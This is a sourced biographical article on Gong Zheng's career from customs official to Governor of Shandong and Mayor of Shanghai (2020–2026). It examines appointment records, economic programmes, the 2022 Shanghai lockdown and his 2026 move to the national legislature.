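# Gong Zheng's career from China's customs administration to Mayor of Shanghai

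## The offices Gong Zheng held and the records of his career

Gong Zheng (龚正), born in Suzhou in March 1960, is a Chinese official who worked in the customs service for more than 25 years and was Mayor of Shanghai from 2020 to September 2026. Between those jobs, he held government and Communist Party posts in two eastern provinces, Zhejiang and Shandong. Since 6 November 2026 he has been a vice-chair of the Financial and Economic Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Caixin's *人事观察｜上海原市长龚正等12名正省级高官转岗全国人大* (2026) lists twelve such appointments, including his.

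### Party office and government office

In a Chinese city or province, the mayor or governor runs the government, and the party secretary runs the local committee of the Communist Party. The party secretary ranks higher, and the mayor or governor is usually a deputy secretary of the same committee. The Mayor of Shanghai is therefore the city's second-ranking official, and officials acknowledge this openly. When Zhu Zhongming took over from Gong in September 2026, he promised to work under the "strong leadership" of the municipal party committee. Huang Lixin, who heads the standing committee of the city's legislature, used the same words in reply. Both speeches are in the official notice of the change, the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *市十六届人大常委会第三十三次会议决定，朱忠明任上海市副市长、代理市长* (2026).

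*New acting mayor picked for Shanghai* (Xing, 2020) reports that Gong went from party secretary of Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, to deputy party secretary of Shandong in 2015. Although his new title had "deputy" in it, the move was not a demotion, because a province outranks the cities inside it.

Shanghai is a municipality directly under the central government, so it ranks with the provinces and its mayor ranks with their governors. Gong's move from Governor of Shandong to Mayor of Shanghai was therefore formally a sideways one. The *Organic Law of Local People’s Congresses and Local People’s Governments* (China Daily, 2022) also places every local government under the State Council, China's cabinet, and requires it to request instructions on major issues. A mayor of Shanghai is thus under both the city's party committee and the cabinet in Beijing. An outsider can rarely tell from a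 city policy alone whether the mayor, the committee or the cabinet wanted it.

### How a mayor gets the post

The party picks the mayor, and the people's congress, the city's legislature, then elects him. Provincial governors are chosen the same way. In *China's Communist Party names new provincial chiefs ahead of fifth plenum*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that on 24 October 2026 the party named six officials to lead the "party groups" of provincial governments, the party's own bodies inside the administration. None of the six was governor yet and no provincial legislature had voted, but Baptista wrote that each was set to take over, since the vote is "generally a procedural step after the party's decision". The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *地方人事调整频密 中共 “70后”升迁牵动二十一大布局* (2026), likewise wrote that three of the officials would become governors "by procedure". By 4 November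 Caixin had run headlines naming two of the six, Liu Qifan in Yunnan and Guo Ningning in Fujian, as acting governors.

Kou explains in *Fast-track promotion* that the Central Organisation Department, the party's personnel office in Beijing, appoints and manages officials from the rank of deputy minister upward. A mayor of Shanghai ranks as a full minister, so Beijing chooses the mayor before the city's legislators vote. Political scientists call this a nomenklatura system, in which the party appoints officials at every rank from the top down to keep complete control of personnel.

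Kou and Tsai argue in *Controlling the cadres* that, at full provincial rank, the party leadership looks for what the party calls "comprehensive qualities" more than professional qualifications. Under Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, these qualities include alignment with Xi. If Kou and Tsai are right, Gong's rise to governor and then mayor does not prove his skill in customs or his results in economic policy. Their evidence concerns a whole class of officials and cannot settle why the party chose any one of them, but inferring ability from promotion has no better support.

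The legislature mostly adds dates and legal titles to the record. Article 14 of the organic law, in China Daily's English text, requires a local people's congress to meet at least once a year. If a mayor leaves between sessions, the standing committee, a smaller body that acts when the full congress is not meeting, accepts the resignation and names an acting mayor, who runs the government until the full congress elects someone. An acting mayor has to be a vice-mayor, so a newcomer from another province receives both titles on the same day. Li Ganjie, who followed Gong in Shandong, went through the same stages there. According to Xinhua's *Shangdong sees new governor, Shanghai has new mayor* (2020), he became deputy governor and acting governor in April 2020, and the provincial congress elected him governor in July.

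### When officials of this rank retire

Kou and Tsai give the retirement age as 65 for officials of full ministerial or provincial rank and 60 for those one step below. At that age, an official should either retire or move to a "second-front" post, which carries a title but no executive power. Party secretaries who also sit in the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, hold a higher rank and can stay until 68, so a large city's party secretary and mayor may have different retirement ages.

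The strength of the rule is still disputed. Kou and Tsai examined the records of 268 senior civilian officials who held office between November 2012 and October 2020, counting a breach when someone was still in post a year after reaching the age limit. They found 13 breaches, ten of them at full ministerial rank, and all ten occurred under Xi. From these breaches and a larger number of late promotions, they conclude that the limits are no longer binding.

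That is a strong conclusion to draw from 13 people in 268, although the share understates the problem because many of the 268 will not have turned 66 within the period and so could not have broken the rule. Other observers saw stricter compliance. The South China Morning Post's *Why is retirement beckoning for 11 members of the Communist Party* reports that some officials of ministerial rank received notice on their 65th birthdays that the party no longer needed them. MacroPolo (2021) looked at 79 personnel changes in the Central Committee, the party's national leading body, since August of that year and found none that departed from the age norms. But counting personnel changes is a poor way to detect overstaying, because an official who stays in his post past 65 does not appear in the count.

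Gong turned 65 in March 2025 and remained mayor until he resigned in September 2026, aged 66 and eighteen months past the age limit. By the test that Kou and Tsai used, his tenure would count as a breach of the rule. The rule is best taken as a strong expectation with room for delay, which makes a departure at about this age unsurprising.

A second age limit applies to promotion, and the two academic accounts disagree on it. Kou and Tsai say that an official of deputy rank becomes ineligible for promotion at 58, while Kou puts the cut-off for reaching full ministerial rank at 63. Gong was under both limits when he became Governor of Shandong in 2017, at 57.

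His present post also fits the pattern. Kou and Tsai describe a deputy headship of the same Financial and Economic Affairs Committee as a typical arrangement for newly retired officials of full ministerial rank. Reuters took the same view of the November 2026 appointments, reporting in AsiaOne's *China shifts former provincial leaders to legislature in 'soft retirement'* (2026) that leadership posts in the legislature often serve as a transitional posting before formal retirement. One exception is Luo Huining, the official Kou and Tsai were discussing. A former party secretary of Shanxi province, he joined the committee in late 2019, but in January 2020 the leadership sent him, already 65, to run the central government's Liaison Office in Hong Kong.

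### What each kind of record can show

Almost everything public about Gong's career comes from a few kinds of document, and each is good for some purposes and useless for others.

The official CV is the most familiar kind of record of Gong's career. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Mayor of Shanghai* (2023), the city's English page on Gong while he was in office, lists his sex, ethnicity, month of birth, party membership and doctorate in economics, but none of his earlier posts. Xing's newspaper summary is fuller. It adds that he took the doctorate at Xiamen University between 2001 and 2004 while holding a job, and that he "left customs" for Zhejiang in 2008. It omits why he left, who wanted him there and whether he had asked to go. Official CVs, which consist of posts and dates, generally omit such details.

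Records of posts and dates allow researchers to compare hundreds of people, which made Kou and Tsai's study of retirement possible. The political scientist Li Cheng similarly studied 108 senior officials born in the 1970s and found that 53.7 per cent of them held doctorates, Lianhe Zaobao reported. CVs can show what type of official Gong is, but they cannot explain him as an individual.

Appointment notices are narrower and more reliable. A legislature or party body issues them on the day it acts, with the exact title, so they should take precedence over later biographies on questions of date. Biographies often get Gong's arrival in Shanghai wrong. The party made him deputy party secretary of Shanghai on Thursday 19 March 2020, with the approval of the Central Committee. On Monday 23 March the standing committee of the city's people's congress accepted the resignation of the previous mayor,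 Ying Yong, and appointed Gong "vice-mayor and acting mayor", the title given in China Daily's *Gong Zheng appointed vice-mayor, acting mayor of Shanghai* (2020), which appeared that morning. The full congress did not elect him mayor until 21 July. Xinhua reported the vote the same day, and Shanghai Daily's *Gong elected as mayor of Shanghai* records both the acting appointment in March and the election in July. China Vitae's *Gong Zheng*, an entry in an online database of Chinese leaders, wrongly gives 23 March as the date he became mayor.

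The error probably arose because China Vitae last revised its entry on 23 March 2020 itself, when news of the appointment was out but the election had not yet happened. The entry also still lists Gong as Governor of Shandong and leaves out his time in Hangzhou.

The four-month gap hardly affects the question of who ran the city government in the spring of 2020, since an acting mayor does the mayor's work. It does matter for any statement about when Gong was elected or how long he held the full title, and a biography that blurs it may contain other errors. Lianhe Zaobao seems to have dropped "acting" as shorthand in the same way on 27 October 2026, when it called Zhu Zhongming Mayor of Shanghai less than eight weeks after the notice that made him acting mayor. The city government's website described his position more precisely, heading his profile *Vice-Mayor and Acting Mayor of Shanghai*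 (2026).

The notice of 4 September 2026 shows that Gong asked to resign as mayor and that the standing committee agreed, but it includes no reason. Routine retirement is the most likely explanation, given his age and the wave of provincial reshuffles that autumn, but this is an inference, and nothing in the notice rules out another cause.

The list of Gong's duties is the best document for establishing his responsibilities, as opposed to his titles. On the 2023 page about him, the list begins with the "comprehensive operations" of the municipal government, followed by nine areas. These include development and reform (with energy and prices), public finance and taxation, the city's free trade zone, and the integration of the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai. The list does not include artificial intelligence, industry or science.

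Gong also had authority over the fields the list doesn't name, because its first item covers the whole government. The list shows which fields the city formally assigned to the mayor by name. A claim that he was directly responsible for one of those fields needs no further evidence, but a similar claim about any other field needs support from another source. A list of this kind also can't show how a mayor spent his time.

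It would be unsafe to treat Gong's work reports and speeches as his personal opinions merely because he delivered them. Every year the mayor delivers a government work report, an account of results and plans, to the people's congress. Gong (2024), in *Report on the Work of the Government*, begins by presenting it "on behalf of the Shanghai Municipal People's Government". The same caution applies to shorter remarks. After the congress elected him again in January 2023, the statement in China Daily's *Shanghai's new leadership elected at municipal people's congress* (2023) was made "on behalf of the nine-member municipal government leadership".

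At the handover of September 2026, Zhu and Huang, who had different jobs, both used the phrase about the party committee's leadership. Both also spoke of a "correct view of political achievement" and of building the "five centres", a standing slogan for Shanghai's economic role. A reader who had only one of the speeches might have mistaken these stock phrases for the speaker's own priorities.

A work report is still good evidence of what the city government had publicly committed itself to, and a series of them can show the year a subject entered the official programme. The reports are weak evidence of what the mayor personally thought, though a departure from the standard wording would be stronger evidence.

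The press outside the official system mostly adds context. The official announcements of November 2026 name the officials and their new committees. Reuters added that such posts often precede retirement and that younger people had often replaced the twelve officials. Lianhe Zaobao related the October appointments to the party congress due in 2027 and assessed which of the new governors might rise further. Both reports rely on published careers and known patterns, interpreted by people who have followed many of them. Neither cites anyone who was present when the party made its decisions. The Reuters report on Gong's new post also covers several military officers who had resigned from the legislature, for reasons it described as "not immediately clear".

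## From customs officer to Governor of Shandong, 1982 to 2020

Gong took his first job in 1982 and stayed in the customs service until December 2008, when he became a vice governor of Zhejiang. In April 2017 he became governor of Shandong, a province of nearly 100 million people. The table lists the posts with known dates.

| Dates | Post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1996 | Deputy director of customs | Tianjin |
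| 2001–2003 | Director and party secretary of customs | Shenzhen |
| 2003–2008 | Deputy head, General Administration of Customs | Beijing |
| December 2008–June 2012 | Vice governor | Zhejiang |
| June 2012–autumn 2013 | Executive vice governor | Zhejiang |
| Autumn 2013–August 2015 | Party secretary | Hangzhou |
| From August 2015 | Deputy party secretary | Shandong |
| From 11 April 2017 | Vice governor and acting governor | Shandong |
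| 26 April 2017–April 2020 | Governor | Shandong |

China Vitae lists no customs post for him between 1982 and 1993 or between 1996 and 2001. Those gaps cover about 16 of his 26 years in the service.

### Education

Gong studied customs management at what is now the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing and graduated in 1982. He joined the Communist Party in April 1985, according to the Shine news item *Party chief promoted*. As a customs officer, he studied at the School of Taxation of Golden Gate University in San Francisco in 1987. A Hangzhou official later called him "open-minded" and said he spoke English reasonably well.

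Gong has a doctorate in economics from Xiamen University, but sources differ on his field. Xinhua's *Gong Zheng appointed acting governor of Shandong* (2017) gives his major as finance, while Shine places him in the Department of Public Economics and Finance. Chinese has one word for public finance (taxes and government spending) and another for the finance of banks and markets, but English often uses "finance" for both. He probably worked on public finance, given the department and his earlier study of taxation. He began the degree while running Shenzhen customs and finished it as a deputy head of the national customs service.

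China Vitae dates his MBA, also from the University of International Business and Economics, to 1994, while other biographical accounts date it to 1997. No university record supports either date. He may have begun a part-time course in 1994 and finished it in 1997, but that is a guess. The later date is safer because China Vitae is wrong about when he became mayor and, as shown below, almost certainly wrong about his time in the Zhejiang government.

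### Customs

CAREC's *China Customs Overview*, a presentation for a cooperation programme among Central Asian countries and China, describes the service as a state enforcement agency. Customs officers apply the Customs Law, the regulations of the State Council and the rules of the General Administration. They have much less room to make policy than a mayor or governor, and a customs director's record mostly reflects how well the office carried out rules from Beijing.

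Gong was in second-tier management in Tianjin, a large northern port. His job in Shenzhen was bigger. The city borders Hong Kong, which is part of China but a separate customs territory, so goods passing between the two must clear customs as if at an international border. China Vitae lists Gong as both director and "secretary" of the Shenzhen office. The second title normally means head of the party committee, so he would have run both the administration and the party organisation.

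The best figures for the scale of the work come from 2008, five years after he left. A presentation on Shenzhen and Hong Kong, also from CAREC, reports that Shenzhen's land crossings handled 151 million travellers that year, or more than 400,000 a day, and 15.2 million vehicles. Goods worth 247 billion US dollars passed through, and officers uncovered 4,636 smuggling cases worth 850 million yuan. Traffic was probably lighter in Gong's time, but the work would have been much the same mixture of stopping smugglers and keeping a large legal trade moving.

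While Gong was in Shenzhen, Hong Kong Customs, across the boundary, reported detecting 187 smuggling cases in 2001 and 226 in 2002, most involving goods bound for the mainland. It also seized about 9 million pirated compact discs each year. The rise in cases could reflect more smuggling or better detection, and in either case it is not evidence of how well Gong ran his own office.

William Zheng reported in *Shanghai set to endorse Gong Zheng as its new mayor* that Gong became a deputy head of the General Administration in 2003. The functions listed in the central authorities' rules for the body, *海关总署职能配置、内设机构和人员编制规定* (2018), include collecting duties, supervising goods in transit, classifying imports and exports, running the bonded zones where companies can process goods before paying duty, and protecting intellectual property at the border. The list also includes health checks and the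 quarantine of plants and animals, but customs took those over only in 2018, long after Gong had left. It is unknown which of the other functions he supervised. The career summaries by China Vitae, Xinhua and Shine do not quote him on smuggling, trade or intellectual property.

Under the same rules, the General Administration has full ministerial rank and sits directly under the State Council, so its deputy heads rank with deputy ministers and vice governors. Gong's transfer to Zhejiang in 2008 was therefore a move into much broader work at the same rank.

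### Zhejiang and Hangzhou

Gong became a vice governor of Zhejiang in December 2008 and later its executive vice governor, the senior deputy who stands in for the governor. China Vitae dates the second post from 2013 to 2015, but other accounts date his promotion to June 2012, which is much better supported.

When Gong left Hangzhou in 2015, Shine reported that he had been an ordinary deputy governor from 2008 to 2012, which fits a promotion in 2012 but not in 2013. It also reported that he had led the party in Hangzhou for two years. China Vitae's dates for the executive post match those two years almost exactly, and its entry omits Hangzhou. Most likely, someone attached the dates of the Hangzhou job to the title of the job before it. A smaller disagreement, over whether he took up the Hangzhou post in September or October 2013, may only reflect the gap between a decision and its announcement.

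Xinhua gave inconsistent accounts of Gong's move to Shandong. On 11 April 2017, it reported that he had moved there from the post of vice governor of Zhejiang. When the provincial congress elected him later that month, Xinhua correctly reported in *Gong Zheng elected governor of Shandong* (2017) that he had come from Hangzhou.

Gong spent only two years in Hangzhou, but they are important because it is the only city or province where he held the top job, party secretary. As governor and later as mayor, he ranked below a party secretary. If he had strong policy preferences of his own, they should be easiest to find in Hangzhou. However, Shine's account of his departure mentions none of the city's policies, including its programme to develop an information economy, so we can't use it to judge how far he shaped them.

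Gong left Hangzhou in August 2015, before the launch of the city's best-known AI project, City Brain. The system uses AI to manage traffic and was developed by Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Hangzhou company Alibaba. *AI a new growth driver to China's manufacturing capacity*, a 2018 CRI radio report, dates the launch to 2016 and states that after a one-year trial City Brain controlled more than 128 traffic lights in a pilot area. Preparations may have begun under Gong, but there is no evidence that they did, so crediting him with the project would be a guess.

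### Governor of Shandong

Gong went to Shandong to replace Wang Junmin, a deputy party secretary who was retiring. Gong had held deputy-ministerial rank since 2003 and remained at that rank until 2017. On 11 April of that year, the standing committee of the provincial people's congress appointed him vice governor and acting governor. China Daily's *Gong Zheng elected governor of Shandong* (2017) dates his election by the full congress to 26 April.

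These dates are easy to get wrong from the news reports. A government news site reposted Xinhua's election story on 1 May without changing "Wednesday" and "earlier this month", so a reader going by the repost date would wrongly place his acting appointment in May instead of April. A new provincial congress re-elected him to a new term on 31 January 2018, also a Wednesday, and China Daily's report of that vote, *Gong Zheng elected governor of Shandong province*, has nearly the same headline as the Xinhua story.

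#### The programme to replace old industries

The main economic policy of his governorship was a programme to shift Shandong from old industries to new ones, called in Chinese, literally, the conversion of old and new "kinetic energy". The State Council approved it in January 2018. China Daily's *Shandong’s New and Old Kinetic Energy Conversion Pilot Zone* (2018) describes it as the first regional development strategy approved after the party congress of October 2017.

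The approved plan, *山东新旧动能转换综合试验区建设总体方案* (2018), judges that Shandong had too much heavy industry and too few new businesses. It calls for cutting surplus capacity in steel, coal, aluminium, thermal power and building materials, and for action against small chemical plants and refineries. Officials were to do this mostly indirectly, by raising standards for pollution, energy use and safety, charging inefficient plants more for water and electricity, and restricting their credit until they closed or improved.

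The plan also listed ten industries to build up. Five were new or fast-growing: information technology, advanced equipment, new energy and materials, marine industries, and health and elderly care. The other five were older industries to modernise, which were chemicals, farming, culture, tourism and finance. Jinan, the provincial capital, and the port cities of Qingdao and Yantai were to lead.

The targets were less demanding than the language around them. Output per worker was to rise from 100,000 yuan in 2016 to 140,000 in 2022, or a little under 6 per cent a year. Output per resident, a slightly different measure, was already growing by 5.9 per cent in 2018, according to *《山东省金融运行报告（2019）》摘要* (2019), a summary by the Jinan branch of the People's Bank of China. Research and development spending was to rise from 2.3 to about 2.7 per cent of the provincial economy. China Daily reported another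 target, for the ten industries to supply 60 per cent of Shandong's output by 2020. The ten include farming, finance, tourism and chemicals, so a province could get a long way towards that figure without changing its economy much.

Part of Gong's role in the programme came from his office. The plan does not name him, but it makes the provincial government, which he headed, responsible for carrying it out. His superior, the party secretary Liu Jiayi, was the public face of the launch. China Electronics News (2018) quoted Liu at the opening meeting in February 2018 describing the programme as a historic opportunity for Shandong. The provincial government also set up a leading group, a committee of senior officials, to direct the work, and in July 2019 the standing committee of the provincial congress turned the policy into a regulation. Both steps appear in a study by the Institute of Ecology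 of the Shandong Academy of Sciences (2021), *山东省新旧动能转换与绿色低碳发展典型经验研究报告*.

The plan's chapter on trade calls for faster customs clearance, a single window for traders' paperwork, more cross-border e-commerce and a trial at Qingdao of car imports outside manufacturers' official channels. As a former deputy head of customs, Gong would have understood these measures better than most governors. But they were standard national policy at the time, and there is no sign that he put them in the plan.

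Gong made his clearest recorded statement on the programme at a press conference in Beijing in July 2019, when he said that the province had closed more than 100,000 heavily polluting enterprises over the previous two calendar years. *Shandong promises new economic pattern for high-quality growth* (Hou, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives no breakdown of this number. Most of the enterprises must have been very small, because the value added by Shandong's larger industrial firms still grew by 5.2 per cent in 2018. Some closed before the State Council had approved the programme, so the closures cannot all be its results.

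Other figures from the first year are mixed. China Daily's *New growth drivers expanding fast in Shandong* (2019) reports that output of industrial robots doubled in 2018 and output of servers rose by 76.2 per cent, while cement production fell by 4.5 per cent. Increases this large can reflect a small starting base. The same article reports that pig iron output rose by 1.8 per cent, although, according to the central bank, the province removed 600,000 tonnes of pig iron capacity that year. Closing furnaces does not reduce output if they were already idle or if the remaining ones produce more.

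The central bank's broader figures show that the doubling of robot output was not typical. High-technology industry grew by 10.9 per cent in 2017, according to the People's Bank of China's *《山东省金融运行报告（2018）》摘要* (2018), and by 9.6 per cent in 2018. Growth in equipment manufacturing fell from 11.0 to 7.5 per cent. Industry as a whole slowed too, so high technology's lead over the average rose from 4.0 to 4.4 percentage points, while equipment manufacturing's lead fell from 4.1 to 2.3. One year is too short to judge a programme due to finish in 2028.

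#### AI policy in Shandong

AI had a small place in the programme from the beginning. The 2018 plan mentions it three times: as a technology to combine with ordinary industry, as one of several core technologies in which Shandong should seek breakthroughs, and as a field for new innovation centres. None of the plan's numerical targets concerns AI. The State Council had issued a national AI development plan on 20 July 2017 (available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017), and a provincial plan that went to the State Council for approval six months later could hardly have omitted AI.

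Shandong went further in May 2019 with a guideline on combining AI with its main industries. China Daily's *Shandong to boost AI industry development* (2019) calls it the first official "AI +" document from a Chinese provincial government. The province named 150 pilot companies and projects, with a total investment of 27.58 billion yuan, and aimed to make AI an important source of growth by 2022 and to lead the country in AI by 2025. The investment equals about 0.4 per cent of Shandong's 2018 output, and the report does not divide it between public and private money. The report cites an official from the provincial department of industry and information technology but does not mention Gong.

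Shandong also had a wider digital policy. The province's digital plan for 2021 to 2025, *山东省“十四五”数字强省建设规划*, cites an earlier "Digital Shandong" plan for 2018 to 2022 as one of its foundations. Gong was governor for most of the first half of that earlier plan, so he led a government with both a digital plan and an AI policy before he went to Shanghai. How much of either came from him, from Liu Jiayi or from the departments is unknown.

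On 9 March 2020, in the last AI decision of Gong's time in Shandong, the Ministry of Science and Technology in Beijing named Jinan one of four new national pilot zones for AI. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* records the announcement, which added to seven zones from 2019. A pilot zone belongs to its city, which has its own party secretary and mayor, so the award is only weak evidence of the governor's interest in AI. The party announced Gong's transfer to Shanghai on 19 March, but he formally remained Governor of Shandong until 17 April.

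## Mayor of Shanghai, 2020 to 2026

The mayor's post in Shanghai opened in February 2020, when the party made the mayor, Ying Yong, party secretary of Hubei, the province where the coronavirus outbreak began. Zheng reported that a public outcry over the handling of the outbreak had prompted a change of leaders in Hubei. The same reshuffle sent Wang Zhonglin, the party secretary of Jinan and a former colleague of Gong's, to run the party in Wuhan, Hubei's capital.

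Ying remained mayor in name until 23 March, when Gong became acting mayor. The week before, Gong had joined the standing committee of the municipal party committee and become a deputy party secretary, China Daily reported. He was elected mayor on 21 July.

*Gong Zheng elected mayor of municipality* (Xing, 2020) reported Gong's speech to the congress that day. He said he was honoured to take over the "relay baton" and promised to complete three tasks that Xi Jinping had announced for Shanghai in late 2018: the integration of the Yangtze River Delta, a new part of the free trade zone at Lin-gang, and a stock market board for science and technology companies. He also promised to keep employment, finance, foreign trade and investment stable while the city continued its Covid precautions. Because the three tasks predate his appointment, the speech is better evidence of what he inherited than of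 what he wanted to do.

The next municipal congress elected him again on 15 January 2023, according to China Daily's *Shanghai's new leadership elected* (2023). Caixin's *人事观察｜上海市政府一把手调整 54岁朱忠明接替66岁龚正* (2026) describes him as a member of two of the party's Central Committees. He already belonged to the 19th when he became mayor, and the second was the 20th, elected in October 2022.

Gong served under two party secretaries. He served under Li Qiang, later China's premier, for a little over two and a half years. Chen Jining replaced Li on 28 October 2022, according to Cliffipedia's *Politics of Shanghai*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

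### The free trade zone and Lin-gang

Lin-gang, on the coast south-east of the city centre, joined Shanghai's free trade zone in 2019. The national leadership wanted the zone to test looser trade and investment rules before other places adopted them. In January 2021, Gong said in the city government's work report that 517 major projects had been signed there, with a total investment of 334.5 billion yuan. After his re-election, he told a city government press conference that in its first three years Lin-gang had issued 283 policies, produced 36 national "firsts" and signed 1,380 projects worth 774.5 billion yuan.

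Both sums are for signed projects. Gong did not say how much of the money companies had spent, and some signed projects are usually delayed or never built. The figures are therefore good evidence of companies' interest in Lin-gang, but much weaker evidence of what they built there.

The Yangshan special comprehensive bonded zone, which serves the city's deep-water port, opened in 2020. The customs service helps run such zones, so the zone was the part of Gong's job as mayor closest to his first career. There is no evidence that he shaped its rules.

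The other two inherited tasks also progressed. A demonstration zone on Shanghai's border with its neighbouring provinces had produced 32 new administrative arrangements by the end of 2020, and the Shanghai Municipal People's Government counted 112 by the end of 2022. The technology board had 215 listed companies at the end of 2020. By the end of 2022, 78 of its companies were from Shanghai, and they had raised more money in their initial public offerings than companies from any other province or city.

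It is unclear how much of this was within a mayor's power. At the press conference Gong described a planned set of reforms for Pudong, the district east of the Huangpu River, that would give the city more freedom over market access and investment. The city could press for these powers but needed the state to grant them. Gong said Shanghai was "cooperating" with national departments to get the plan issued and would then work through the items that the state had authorised.

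### Trade and foreign investment

Shanghai's foreign trade was 3.5 trillion yuan in 2020, up 2.3 per cent. Its economy grew by 1.7 per cent that year after shrinking by 6.7 per cent in the first quarter. Gong was acting mayor for only the last nine days of that quarter, so he had little to do with the fall. The economy recovered while he was in charge, but national policy and the reopening of factories across China would have helped the city's economy under any mayor.

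Foreign investment in Shanghai was strong, according to the city's own figures. The table combines figures from Gong's January 2021 work report and his press conference two years later.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment received (US dollars) | 20.23 billion | 23.5 billion |
| New regional headquarters of multinational companies | 51 | 60 |
| Total regional headquarters | 771 | 891 |
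| New foreign research centres | 20 | 25 |
| Total foreign research centres | 481 | 531 |

The 2022 total was a record, even though most residents spent about two months of that year shut in their homes. When a Lianhe Zaobao reporter asked for the "secret", Gong credited the size of the market, market-based rules, legal protection for investors and international standards. A less flattering explanation is that investment often follows decisions made in earlier years, in which case any effect of the lockdown on investors would appear later. Shine's *Shanghai targets GDP growth at over 5.5 pct in 2023* (2023) reports 103 billion dollars of foreign investment over five years, about 15.8 per cent more than in the previous five, though Gong was in office for less than three years of the later period.

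He was less successful with growth. Gong defended the 2023 target of more than 5.5 per cent as realistic, partly because growth would be measured against a very weak 2022. The economy grew by 5 per cent, to 4.72 trillion yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Highlights from the Shanghai Municipal Government Work Report* (2024). That is a respectable rate for a rich city, but it missed the target despite the low base.

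### The lockdown of 2022

Shanghai had a good reputation for handling Covid until March 2022. It closed individual buildings or neighbourhoods and avoided testing its whole population. In his report on 2020, Gong called the city's campaign "outstanding" and noted that it had sent 1,649 medical workers to Hubei. The city had also received 1.9 million travellers from abroad, more than a quarter of everyone who entered China by air.

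The Omicron variant spread too fast for this method. The political scientist Dali Yang describes what followed in a chapter of Henry's *Party Watch Annual Report 2022* (2023), a volume on Chinese politics. As late as 26 March, Wu Fan, a leading public health expert in the city, insisted that Shanghai was too important to the country to lock down. The following evening the city announced a two-stage lockdown, with four days for the districts east of the Huangpu and then four for the rest. On 30 March Li Qiang extended the restrictions to the whole city, and they lasted until the end of May.

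#### Who decided

Yang argues that Xi and the national leadership imposed the lockdown on a city government that had tried to avoid one. No published order proves this, so he relies on the city's sudden reversal, a later official statement that it had acted "under the guidance of the National Expert Group", and a Politburo meeting on 28 March whose subject the party did not disclose. The evidence is circumstantial but persuasive, because it is hard to see why the city's leaders would otherwise have overturned their own policy so suddenly. From 2 April, Vice-Premier Sun Chunlan was in Shanghai directing the campaign for the central government.

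#### What Gong is recorded as doing

The city announced the lockdown in the name of its Covid leadership group, which Gong and Li jointly headed, so Gong shared formal responsibility for it, whoever made the decision. On 22 March the two men met a supervision team from the State Council, but Yang quotes only Li from that meeting. Li also gave the speech on 30 March that closed the whole city.

The record for April mostly shows Gong accompanying Sun. Xinmin Evening News listed him, as head of the Shanghai Municipal People's Government, among the participants in her inspection on 15 and 16 April, when she demanded that infected people and their contacts be moved to quarantine faster. He and Li attended her meetings over the next two days. The reports give Sun's instructions at length but include nothing Gong said.

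Gong's fullest recorded remarks from those weeks date from 25 April, when he spoke at the Shanghai end of a State Council video conference on corruption. He told officials of the Shanghai Municipal People's Government to sort carefully through the problems that residents had reported during the outbreak, "find shortcomings" and improve their work. He also called for zero tolerance of corruption that harmed residents. By telling officials to review the reported problems, he acknowledged that residents had real complaints, but he did not say which complaints he meant. The rest of the speech was standard party language.

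Gong did not explain the lockdown to the public when it began. Yang writes that none of the city's top leaders appeared at the daily press briefings to do so, leaving health and commerce officials to explain it. Wu Fan had to defend the measure she had just ruled out. A source told Yang that Wu also had to make an internal self-criticism for her earlier statements.

#### What the city did, and how it answered its critics

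On 22 April the party committee and the Shanghai Municipal People's Government began nine "actions" to end transmission outside quarantine, including mass testing, contact tracing and disinfection. Officials took infected people and their contacts to quarantine centres. In May, local enforcers put fences around buildings, and in some suburbs they locked people inside their homes if they had tested positive.

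The city had promised that food would be plentiful. McGregor (2022), in *China has always banned dissent*, reported for Fortune that the lockdown had left millions without regular access to food and that authorities had separated children from their parents. Patients with illnesses other than Covid struggled to get permission to leave home, find transport and be admitted to hospital. The official count of Covid deaths was 595 by 11 June 2022. Volunteers listed more than 200 people who had died at least partly because they could not get medical care. Both counts are incomplete. Yang notes that few of the deaths in care homes entered the Covid figures, while the volunteers could list only the cases they heard about.

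The city answered some of the criticism on 31 March, when Ma Chunlei, secretary-general of the municipal government, conceded that Shanghai had been "insufficiently prepared", in the words of Medical Xpress' *Shanghai official says virus response lacking as city grinds to halt* (2022). He also accepted residents' criticism, according to The Star (2022). But he spoke on the fourth day of the lockdown, before the worst shortages and the harshest enforcement, so his admission was not a response to complaints about them.

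The city's later replies were more defensive. It narrowed the forced disinfection of homes after public objections and legal challenges, but municipal officials also tried to present the harshest measures as decisions of residents' committees, which are legally self-governing neighbourhood bodies. Gu Wanming, a veteran journalist, rejected this and held the party and government responsible. Gu's argument was stronger, because the committees were carrying out a campaign that the city had ordered. When the restrictions ended, officials thanked the people of Shanghai but did not apologise, which Qu Weiguo, a professor at Fudan University, found regrettable (quoted in Caixin Global, 2022).

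At his press conference in January 2023, Gong said 2022 had been very hard and that the economy had made a "V-shaped" recovery from the epidemic and other unexpected shocks. The city had cut taxes and fees by more than 300 billion yuan, and over 60 per cent of the companies it surveyed had benefited directly. The only question about Covid was about care for patients after China dropped its zero-Covid policy. Gong replied that hospitals had raised the number of intensive care beds to more than 7,500, and he thanked medical workers. No reporter asked about the lockdown, and Gong did not bring it up.

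Gong said that day that people's lives had continued to improve in 2022, citing average disposable income of about 79,000 yuan. But according to official figures, incomes rose 2.0 per cent that year and consumer prices rose 2.5 per cent, so the average resident could buy slightly less than the year before.

Gong kept his job after the lockdown. Yang concludes that better management could have prevented much of the hunger and lack of medical care, both of which were matters for the government Gong led. It is unknown which supply or hospital decisions Gong made himself.

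### Resignation and successor

About five weeks passed between the first public sign of Gong's departure and the election of his successor. On 29 August 2026 Zhu Zhongming, a deputy party secretary of Shanghai, chaired a meeting of the city government's party group as its secretary. Gong remained mayor for another six days, which suggests that the party had settled the succession before the legislature acted.

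On 4 September the standing committee of the municipal congress accepted Gong's resignation and appointed Zhu vice-mayor and acting mayor. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government gave no reason in its notice, and Gong was past the usual retirement age. He had run the city government for almost six and a half years, including a little over six as elected mayor.

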